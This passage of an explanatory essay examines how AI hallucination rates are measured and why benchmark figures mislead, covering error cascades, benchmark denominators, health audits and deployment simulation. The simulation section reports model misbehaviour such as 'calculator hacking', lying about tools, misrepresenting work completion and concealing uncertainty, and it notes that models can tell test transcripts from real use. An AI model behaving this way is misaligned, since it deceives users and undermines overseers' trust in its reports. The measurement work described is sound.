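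Such clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a model will make many errors about an obscure subject anyway. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both true and false claims, which narrowed the gap to 29% against 50%. Zhao and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.1, between neighbouring errors in GPT-4o's biographies. They compared each claim with the average for its own answer, which excludes clustering that arises because some people are more obscure than others.

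Chakrabarti then tried to stop early errors from leading to more. A larger model from the same family ran alongside the one writing the answer. Whenever the larger model gave a high probability to a word that the smaller one underrated, the program briefly adjusted the smaller model's probabilities. The adjustment lowered the probability of words on which the two models' disagreement was far from the average, while keeping the average disagreement the same. With the best setting for each model, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models from three families. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it fell from 35% to 13%.

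This suggests that many later errors are avoidable, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The Qwen3 results come from about 20 starting answers per model, and Chakrabarti picked the best setting after seeing the results. He kept the average disagreement fixed so that the larger model couldn't simply supply its own answers. But the larger model still determined when to intervene and which words became less likely, so some of the improvement may come from its better knowledge. Chakrabarti calls the result a ceiling on what such a method could achieve. A company already running the larger model could use it instead.

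I would not apply these percentages to a leading commercial chatbot. The models were small, were tested in English without search, and had step-by-step reasoning turned off. Even the largest got 11% of its claims wrong at the start of an answer on the easiest of the three tests. The rise in errors over an answer is more likely to apply to commercial chatbots, since GPT-4o also became less accurate in longer answers. Whether this rise gets steeper with size in much larger models is an open question.

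### Conversations and chains of steps

A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation so far, including any mistakes it has made, as input for its next reply. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in models' first replies reappeared in later ones.

Errors can do more damage in an agent, a system that carries out a task through many steps with little supervision. Suppose an agent looks up an exchange rate, converts an invoice and enters the total in a company's accounts. If the rate is wrong, the total will be wrong, even if the agent does the other two steps correctly. By contrast, a wrong date in a biography usually doesn't make the other claims wrong.

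*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same independence assumption. If a model gets each step right with probability q and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps without error with probability q^t. At 99% accuracy per step, its chance of success falls below half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps, so if the error rate per step is ten times lower, the model can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

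The researchers then tested whether the error rate per step stays constant. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn they gave it one word, and it had to look up the number and add it to a running total. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have an 86% chance of making no mistakes in 15 turns.

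To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Sinha and colleagues scored only the latest update, so a correct addition to a wrong total could still count as correct. The drop shows that the models made new mistakes as well as carrying the old ones forward. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history was correct, but they also became less accurate when it contained errors.

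Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that didn't reason, removing earlier turns also helped, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. A separate test measured how many words a model could process in one reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5, with reasoning, could handle 2,176. At a constant error rate, that would be about one mistake per 10,000 words.

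These results are better evidence about chains of errors than the small drop in GPT-4o's biographies, because the researchers controlled both the task and the earlier mistakes. But adding numbers from a list is much simpler than most real work, where a system can often reach a correct result in several ways and go back to fix a mistake. The formula overestimates failure when a failed step is obvious, as when a program fails to run and the agent tries again, but a plausible but wrong exchange rate produces no error message to prompt another try.

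## What hallucination benchmarks measure

According to CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. If a different test gave the same model 3%, both figures could be correct, because a published rate depends on which questions the testers ask, how they grade the answers, and what they divide the number of errors by.

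### SimpleQA and the choice of questions

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, the test used in the earlier comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each question has a single indisputable answer, and a grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The OpenAI researchers collected the questions "adversarially" against GPT-4, meaning that they looked for questions that were hard for GPT-4.

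Choosing questions this way makes error rates much higher than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose GPT-4 gets 50 of 1,000 everyday questions wrong, and a test designer keeps only those 50. GPT-4's error rate is then 100% on the test, although it was 5% on the original questions. A newer model that gets 25 of the 50 wrong has an error rate of 50% on the test, but its error rate on the other 950 questions is unknown.

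The selection kept the test difficult for later models, as intended. Bang and colleagues note that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, both answered less than 40% of the questions correctly. They also say that older question sets such as TriviaQA had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. A test of ordinary questions would have the same problem, since most strong models would get nearly all of them right.

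SimpleQA's three grades allow more than one error rate, because wrong answers can be counted as a share of all questions or only of those the model attempted. GPT-5-mini gave a wrong answer to 20.8% of the plain questions, but to 57% of those it attempted. For o4-mini, which attempted almost every question, the two rates are 77% and 79%. The rate over all questions shows how often GPT-5-mini misleads people who ask such questions, while the rate over attempted questions is more useful for judging whether to trust an answer it has already given.

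The answers are also very short, normally with one claim each, so the claim-level and answer-level error rates are the same, and the test can't measure the extra errors that come with longer answers.

### AA-Omniscience and the choice of denominator

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs AA-Omniscience. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. Models answer closed-book. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

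incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

Correct answers don't appear anywhere in this formula. It gives the share of a model's failures that were wrong answers, as opposed to partial answers or abstentions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains that a high value therefore indicates overconfidence, not ignorance. To find how many answers in 100 are wrong, multiply the rate by the share of questions that the model did not get right:

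wrong answers per 100 = (100 − correct answers per 100) × hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis also reported that GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or 37% of all the questions. That is less than half the error rate readers might infer from the 86% figure.

The company's main score, the number of correct answers per 100 questions minus the number of incorrect ones, can be used as a check. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a score of 43, so the model gave 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, or 73% of the 33 it didn't get right. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51%. Astra scored 44 and 43 at two slightly lower effort settings. If its score at maximum effort was also about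 43, it got about 62 answers in 100 right and about 19 wrong.

The table gives these results per 100 questions, along with two from version 1.1, which has different questions. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of all right and wrong answers. The Gemini 4 Carbon row adds up to 101 because of rounding.

| Model and test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of right and wrong |
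|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, v1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra, v1 | 62 | 19 | 19 | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

Fable 5.1 answers about five more questions per 100 correctly than Astra, but it also gets about five more wrong because it attempts more. The two models score almost the same because each wrong answer cancels one right answer. That weighting is a poor fit for doctors and lawyers, who should prefer Astra on these results because a wrong answer in their work may do far more damage than a missing one.

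The hallucination rate can also go up when a model improves. A model might get 50 questions right, get 20 wrong and decline 30. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it answered wrongly on 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong and declines ten. Its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, even though it gives the same number of wrong answers as before.

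The rate and the number of wrong answers sometimes move together. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with accuracy 4 points higher. By the same arithmetic, Sol gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions and Astra about 19. The company's headline that Astra "hallucinates half as much" is therefore fair for this set of questions.

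Models improved a lot on this test within a year. In the first results, published in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), only three leading models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, which means it answered about 31% incorrectly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Grok 4 answered about 39% of the questions incorrectly and GPT-5 about 49%.

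At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%, so it answered at most four questions in 100 incorrectly. Its overall score was outside the top three, which puts its accuracy below about 49%, so it must have declined or only partly answered about half the questions or more. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11% and the highest overall score, 54. It answered about five questions in 100 incorrectly and 59 correctly, which makes it more useful than Argon for most people.

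A model with no knowledge can still get a low hallucination rate by abstaining. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older version of the benchmark, at 1%.

### Vectara's test and the supplied document

Vectara, a company that sells software for searching and summarising documents, has tracked hallucination in summaries since 2023. A model summarises an article, and a grading program checks whether the article supports the summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain content the article doesn't support, even if that content is true.

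Vectara has since introduced a harder version to distinguish between the newest models, using articles it keeps private. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* describes a collection of more than 7,700 articles, from 50 to 24,000 words long, and warns against applying the results to tasks other than summarising. Vectara also reports the average length of each model's summaries and how often the model produces one. Both figures matter because a model can lower its hallucination rate by writing a single safe sentence or refusing to summarise difficult articles.

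The model doesn't have to remember anything for this test, because every fact it needs is in the article. That makes the test much easier than SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience, and a model's score on one kind of test is little help in predicting its score on the other. GPT-4o got less than 40% of SimpleQA right, but its hallucination rate was 15.85% in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). The poster describes a related Vectara project with a different grader. Rates for its selected models ranged from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B.

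Suppose a model with GPT-5.5's results on AA-Omniscience also summarises 1,000 articles and adds something unsupported in 30 of them. Its hallucination rate is 86% on AA-Omniscience and 3% on the summaries. Much of the gap comes from the difficulty of the questions, but the denominators also differ. The 3% is a share of all summaries, while AA-Omniscience calculates hallucinations as a share of failures. If the model produced a summary every time, all 30 of its failures were hallucinations, so AA-Omniscience's formula would give the same summaries a rate of 100%.

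### Audits in health and public services

Some researchers have tested chatbots on subjects that people ask about. In an audit published in *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues rated 49.6% of answers problematic (30% "somewhat" and 19.6% "highly"), according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026).

For the audit, in February 2025, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance). Two experts in each subject rated the answers, 250 in total. Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026) describes the prompts as "adversarial-like", designed to push the chatbots towards misinformation or advice that could harm a patient.

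These prompts are a reasonable way to find weaknesses, because people with mistaken beliefs about vaccines do ask leading questions. The chatbots were bad at resisting such questions and, according to ScienceAlert, refused only two of the 250 they were asked. Nobody knows what share of real health questions resemble the audit's prompts, so the result doesn't mean that half of all health answers are problematic, though many readers will take the title of BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026), that way. The 49.6% also isn't strictly a hallucination rate, because an answer could be problematic for the advice it gives without stating a false fact.

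The sample is too small to rank the chatbots. Grok gave problematic answers 58% of the time, ChatGPT 52% and Meta AI 50%, but each answered only 50 questions. Grok gave just four more problematic answers than Meta AI, and the margin of error for each chatbot is about 14 percentage points either way.

The chatbots are also old by now. A smaller audit, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, asked four newer ones 11 questions each about a wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave no such answers. None of the 44 answers was potentially harmful.

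The two audits used different questions and different standards, so the drop from 50% to 18% doesn't show that chatbots improved in the year or so between them. ChatGPT 5.5's clean record doesn't prove much either, because a chatbot that made an error in one answer out of five would still get through 11 questions without an error about 9% of the time. The record does show that GPT-5.5's 86% on AA-Omniscience predicts little about its answers to common medical questions.

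*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), from the British research organisation the Open Data Institute, tested models using a far larger sample. The set contains more than 22,000 questions that a member of the public might ask about government services, such as "How do I apply for Universal Credit?" Each is paired with an answer based on the government's website, gov.uk. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the institute concluded that popular models can't provide reliable information on services such as health, taxes and benefits.

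With 22,000 questions, chance hardly affects the result. If a model answered all of them and got half wrong, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. But the researchers used software to generate the questions from gov.uk, so the mix reflects what the government publishes, not necessarily what people ask. A page about an obscure licence might produce as many questions as a page about a benefit that millions of people claim. Estimating how often the public gets a wrong answer would require weighting each question by how often people ask it.

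### Errors in answer keys and graders

A benchmark can mark a correct answer wrong because its answer key is mistaken. Artificial Analysis used a language model to generate the original AA-Omniscience questions from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that, for version 1.1, the company corrected questions that were ambiguous or contained errors. It also added new questions and removed both those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published. The set shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000, and most models' scores fell. Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46, though the model itself may not have changed. The company warns that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

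Mistakes in the answer key matter most for the models with the fewest wrong answers. If the key is wrong for one question in 100, this makes little difference to GPT-5.5, which has 37 wrong answers per 100, but it could account for a fifth of the wrong answers from Gemini 4 Carbon, which has about five. Such mistakes can also badly distort AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. With the same key, a model that answered all 100 questions correctly would have 99 marked right and one marked wrong, giving it a hallucination rate of 100%.

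Models may also have seen a test's questions in training. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1. The scores were almost perfectly correlated and differed by 0.2 points on average, so the models had probably not memorised the public questions at launch. That could change as newer models train on text that includes the questions.

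Grading programs make mistakes of their own. A grader can miss a hallucination or flag a summary that contains none. The measured rate is

measured rate = true rate × share of hallucinations caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good answers wrongly flagged

A grader's false alarms distort low hallucination rates much more than high ones, because a model with a low rate produces more good summaries that can be wrongly flagged. Suppose a grader catches 80% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones (both figures are invented). If 3% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination, the measured rate will be 7.3%, and two-thirds of the flagged summaries will be fine. If a better model has a true rate of 1%, its measured rate will be 5.8%. The first model hallucinates three times as often as the second, but its measured rate is only 1.5 percentage points higher.

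In summarisation tests, both specially trained detectors and general-purpose model graders still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately, according to Vectara's *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Human readers therefore need to check a low score on such a test, or a difference of a point or two between models, before anyone relies on it.

Grading is easier on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, where the grader compares a short reply with a short reference answer. But AA-Omniscience uses only one grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same company as some of those it grades. Artificial Analysis uses three models from different companies to grade AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, to reduce favouritism towards related models. Favouritism is less likely when there is a fixed answer to compare with, but the grader still has to decide whether "the late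 1890s" is correct, partially correct or wrong when the reference answer is 1897.

### Which figures can be multiplied by use

Multiplying AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate by the volume of use never gives the correct number of false answers. GPT-5.5's rate is 86%, so if people asked it a million questions exactly like those in the test, this calculation would give 860,000 wrong answers, when the actual number would be about 370,000.

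Even the converted figure, 37 per 100, applies only to closed-book answers to questions of that difficulty. If 2% of a million real questions were that hard, GPT-5.5 would give about 7,400 wrong answers to those 20,000, and the test provides no estimate for the other 980,000. The same limit applies to the share of SimpleQA questions that a model gets wrong. Testing a search product such as Google's AI Overviews on those questions measures how it handles hard trivia, not ordinary searches.

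Vectara's rate is better suited to estimating the number of errors, because it is measured per summary, and companies produce and count summaries. A publisher that summarises 10,000 news articles a month could multiply that number by the rate if it uses the same model, its articles and summaries resemble Vectara's, and human readers have checked how often the grader is wrong. The rate would not help estimate errors in a chatbot's answers to general questions.

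The *BMJ Open* percentage shouldn't be multiplied by the number of health questions people ask, because the researchers chose prompts likely to produce bad answers. An error rate from the Open Data Institute's questions could be multiplied by the number of public-service questions people ask, but only if each test question is weighted by how often people ask it and the system is set up like the one tested.

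Ratios between models' error rates don't carry over to ordinary use either. Astra gave about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Omniscience, but it answered only about four more questions per 100 correctly. Most of the improvement came from Astra declining or only partly answering questions that Sol would have answered wrongly. Declining more often can't reduce errors on questions that both models would answer correctly, which include many everyday ones.

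## Estimating the error rate in real use

To estimate how many false answers a chatbot gives, researchers need its error rate on the questions people really ask. Measuring this rate requires a random sample of real conversations and a reliable way to check the answers. Outsiders rarely have access to the conversations, so the best figures come from the developers, who also decide whether to publish them.

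### ChatGPT in August 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives error rates for four models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled. GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, got 4.5% of its claims wrong, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The figures for its predecessor, o3, were 12.7% and 22.0%. On SimpleQA without web access, GPT-5 Thinking got 40% of the questions wrong, about eight times its rate of major errors on ChatGPT prompts.

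The 4.5% and the 4.8% are surprisingly close. OpenAI also charted an average of 7.2 correct claims per answer for GPT-5 Thinking, which implies about 7.5 claims in total. If each claim independently had a 4.5% chance of being wrong, 29% of answers would contain an error. The table repeats this calculation for the other models.

| Model | Claims wrong | Claims per answer | Answers with any error, if errors were independent | Answers with a major error, as measured |
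|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The gap arises partly because the claim-level rate includes minor errors, while the answer-level rate counts only major ones. Errors are also concentrated in fewer answers than they would be if they occurred independently. The published figures don't show how much each effect contributes.

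Between 4.8% and about 34% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers contained a false claim. The lower limit is the share of answers with a major error. The upper limit assumes that the model's false claims, about 34 per 100 answers, each appeared in a different answer. If the faulty answers averaged two false claims each, the share would be 17%. The 4.8% is probably the most useful of these figures for estimating incidents, since a major error is more likely to affect what the user does.

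The 4.8% rate applies only to GPT-5 Thinking, which ChatGPT used mainly for harder questions. ChatGPT sent most questions to a faster model, gpt-5-main, which made a major error in 11.6% of its answers on this test. The chance of a major error in a typical ChatGPT answer at the time was therefore probably closer to one in nine than to one in 21. Neither rate covers use of the models without browsing, which OpenAI says is common among business customers' API requests.

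A model grader with web access checked the claims. To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to identify real errors the people had missed.

Agreement of 75% is low when errors are this rare. If 4.5% of claims are false, a grader that marks every claim true will be right 95.5% of the time. The people may have judged a sample with an unusually large share of doubtful claims, which would make 75% a better result, but OpenAI gives no breakdown, so the exact rates are quite uncertain. The comparison between models is more reliable, because the same grader checked all four and o3's rate of major errors was more than four times that of GPT-5 Thinking.

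### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, again used representative ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors. With browsing, its error rate was below 1% in each of five fields: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events.

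OpenAI showed the overall rates only in charts. According to the news site Aigazine, the share of wrong claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shares of answers with a major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively.

If Aigazine read the charts correctly, OpenAI's method probably changed between August and December. GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but its rate of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. With 7.5 claims per answer, a claim-level rate of 1.1% gives about eight false claims per 100 answers. Nearly all of them would have to be major errors, each in a different answer, to produce the 7.3%. In August there were about 34 false claims per 100 answers, and fewer than five of those answers contained a major one. OpenAI could have changed the grader, the way it split answers into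 claims or the mix of prompts, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be treated as a trend.

By April 2026, when it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI was reporting hallucination only on conversations that users had flagged for errors. It did the same in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. Both cards report how often a model made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, and Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. Because all the conversations had been flagged, the absolute rates for these three models don't describe ordinary use.

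Flagged conversations are a sensible choice for checking whether a new model has stopped making known mistakes. But they are unusually hard, and users can flag only the errors they notice. The errors users miss are the most likely to cause harm, and these enter the sample only if they appear in the same conversation as one that somebody caught.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's tests for two kinds of hallucination and for whether the model accepts false premises or gives in to pressure. Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure. This ranking doesn't give an error rate per answer in ordinary use, so it can't be used to estimate how many hallucinations Claude produces.

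### Simulating a release before it happens

OpenAI has developed a way to estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary use before anyone uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
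2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a set of instructions for a model grader, one for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often each occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

This method avoids the selection problem of the SimpleQA questions and the flagged conversations, because the prompts are an approximately random sample of what people send. It also makes the model less likely to detect a test. When shown complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work, separate runs of the same model classified at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for the simulated conversations was close to the rate for real use.

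Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The results may therefore not apply to a law firm that uploads contracts, for example.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across three new models, which gave 60 forecasts to compare with the actual rates. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation could be high despite errors of this size because the rates ranged from about one to more than 300 per 100,000 replies. For example, a forecast of 20 per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurs 60 times per 100,000 is wrong by a factor of three,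 but it still places that behaviour between the very rare and the fairly common ones.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute the error to differences between the simulated environment and the one in which ChatGPT runs. They estimate that the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold if the environments had matched.

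A simple alternative is to assume that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation was closer in eight. Developers mostly want to know about such changes, so the method seems useful despite its disappointing average result.

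The team also improved its simulation and revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the real rates.

#### Which forecasts concern false statements

None of the 20 categories counts ordinary factual mistakes. Eleven cover matters such as violence, harassment and sexual content. Of the other nine, seven involve the model misleading the user, mostly about its own work. The table gives their rates per 100,000 replies.

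| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

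The simulation correctly predicted that false reports about tools would roughly triple. But it also predicted that fabricated facts, the category closest to hallucination, would fall by half. They rose by about a fifth, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

"Fabricated facts" is also a narrow category. A reply counts only if the model presents something as true although its own written reasoning indicates that it isn't, so a wrong birthday given without any sign of doubt in the reasoning doesn't count. That helps explain why the rate for GPT-5.4 was only 0.32% of replies, while GPT-5 Thinking made a major factual error in 4.8% of its answers. The GPT-5.2 card reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1, but this rate has the same limitation because OpenAI's monitors also looked for signs in the model's reasoning.

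Even this narrow count is doubtful. OpenAI says its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than its other graders, so a larger share of the replies it flags are false alarms. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms. For example, a real name in a reply could look invented if it had been removed from the user's message.

OpenAI used simulation again for GPT-5.6 Sol and forecast that concealed uncertainty would be 10% lower than in GPT-5.5. To check the simulation, it reran GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, and the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. But OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the real rates, because it had since changed the procedure too much. Without that check, a simulation is still informative about differences between models,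 but readers have to trust its absolute rates.

The obvious next step would be to add a grader for ordinary factual errors. OpenAI already had one in August 2025, when it checked answers to representative prompts, so the obstacle is unlikely to be technical. Outsiders could make a rougher estimate. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

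### Estimates from public conversations

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a test built from a public collection of a million real chats. The researchers selected 400 conversations, each with two questions and two replies, and labelled all 800 replies by hand. They found hallucinations in 251 replies (31.4%).

That figure includes errors outside the definition used for counting incidents. Of the 251 replies, 85 conflicted with the user's request. For example, one user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model described the drug instead. Another nine replies contradicted themselves or the earlier conversation. The remaining 157, or 19.6% of all replies, contradicted known facts.

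The chats date from April to August 2023 and involve 25 models of that period, so even 19.6% is far above the rate for a leading chatbot in 2026. Ren and colleagues also dropped requests for stories and code, which raises the hallucination rate because such requests rarely call for facts. They kept only English conversations of exactly two exchanges, and leaving out longer ones may lower the rate. Mathematics questions and questions about dates had the highest rate, 60%.

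The labels are uncertain too. Three people labelled the first 200 conversations, and their agreement was only moderate (0.591 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One person labelled the other 200.

AuthenHallu shows that hallucinations cluster within real conversations. If hallucinations in a conversation's two replies were independent, 53% of conversations would contain at least one. The actual share was 41%, because 88 conversations had hallucinations in both replies, compared with about 39 expected under independence. A user who has received one false answer therefore has more reason to doubt the next.

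#### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Labelling replies by hand is slow, so researchers would like to automate it. Ren and colleagues tested six open models as hallucination detectors on the same 800 replies. The best, Qwen3-32B, flagged 65% of the replies that contained a hallucination (its recall), and 63% of the replies it flagged contained one (its precision).

Counting flagged replies gives very different estimates of the hallucination rate depending on the detector. Calculated from the published precision and recall, the share of replies flagged was about 14% for Mistral-7B, 32% for Qwen3-32B and 42% for Gemma-3-27B. Qwen3-32B came close to the true rate of 31.4% only because its 94 false alarms roughly cancelled out the 89 hallucinations it missed.

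Researchers can correct the count if they know how accurate the detector is:

estimated rate = share flagged × precision / recall

Multiplying the detected rate by the detector's precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by its recall adds back the hallucinations it missed. For Mistral-7B, 14.1% × 0.62 / 0.28 gives about 31%, which is the correct rate. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) applied a correction of this kind to estimates for 30 languages. It used questions that a language model had written from Wikipedia articles, so its results describe encyclopedic questions, which are only part of what people ask chatbots.

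The correction is exact only when the precision comes from replies with the same hallucination rate as those being counted. Suppose someone uses Qwen3-32B to detect hallucinations in the replies of a newer chatbot, which hallucinates in 5% of them. In AuthenHallu, Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged about 17% of the replies without hallucinations. If it does the same here, it will flag about 19.5% of all replies, and only one flag in six will be right. Correcting with the old precision of 63% gives an estimate of 19%, almost four times the true rate. As chatbots improve, researchers therefore have to label more replies by hand to measure their detectors' precision again.

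### Errors too rare to sample

A sample of a few thousand answers is enough to measure an error that occurs in one answer out of 20. Some of the worst errors, such as a tenfold mistake in a child's dose of a particular medicine, may be far rarer. A developer could find none of these in a large sample, and the model could still make many of them in a year of real use.

If a share p of answers contain an error, the chance of seeing none in n random answers is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer that checks n random answers and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. With 300,000 error-free answers, the limit is one in 100,000, or 10,000 errors per billion answers. Lowering it to ten errors per billion would require checking 300 million answers and finding no errors.

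The rule also holds only if the grader never misses an error. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations. They assumed their search would reliably find a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This let them rule out new behaviours in more than about 0.003% of replies, or 29,000 per billion. The simple rule would have given a limit of about 4,300 per billion.

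One suggestion is to deliberately sample more of the conversations in which a failure is likely and then correct for the oversampling. In a hypothetical case, one question in 1,000 is about the dose of a medicine. A random sample of 300,000 questions contains about 300 of these, and finding no dangerous errors in the 300 answers shows only that fewer than 1% of dosing answers are dangerously wrong. If the developer instead checks the answers to 300,000 dosing questions and finds no dangerous errors, the upper limit falls to one in 100,000 dosing answers. Since dosing questions are one in 1,000, that is at most ten dangerous dosing answers per billion answers of all kinds. The developer has to know in advance which subjects are risky, and checking dosing questions provides no information about dangerous errors on other subjects.

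In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each prompt was to lead to a bad output, rather than recording only whether it did. They could estimate even very small probabilities. The highest probability they found rose predictably as they tried more prompts, so they could forecast how high it would be in a much larger set. The forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

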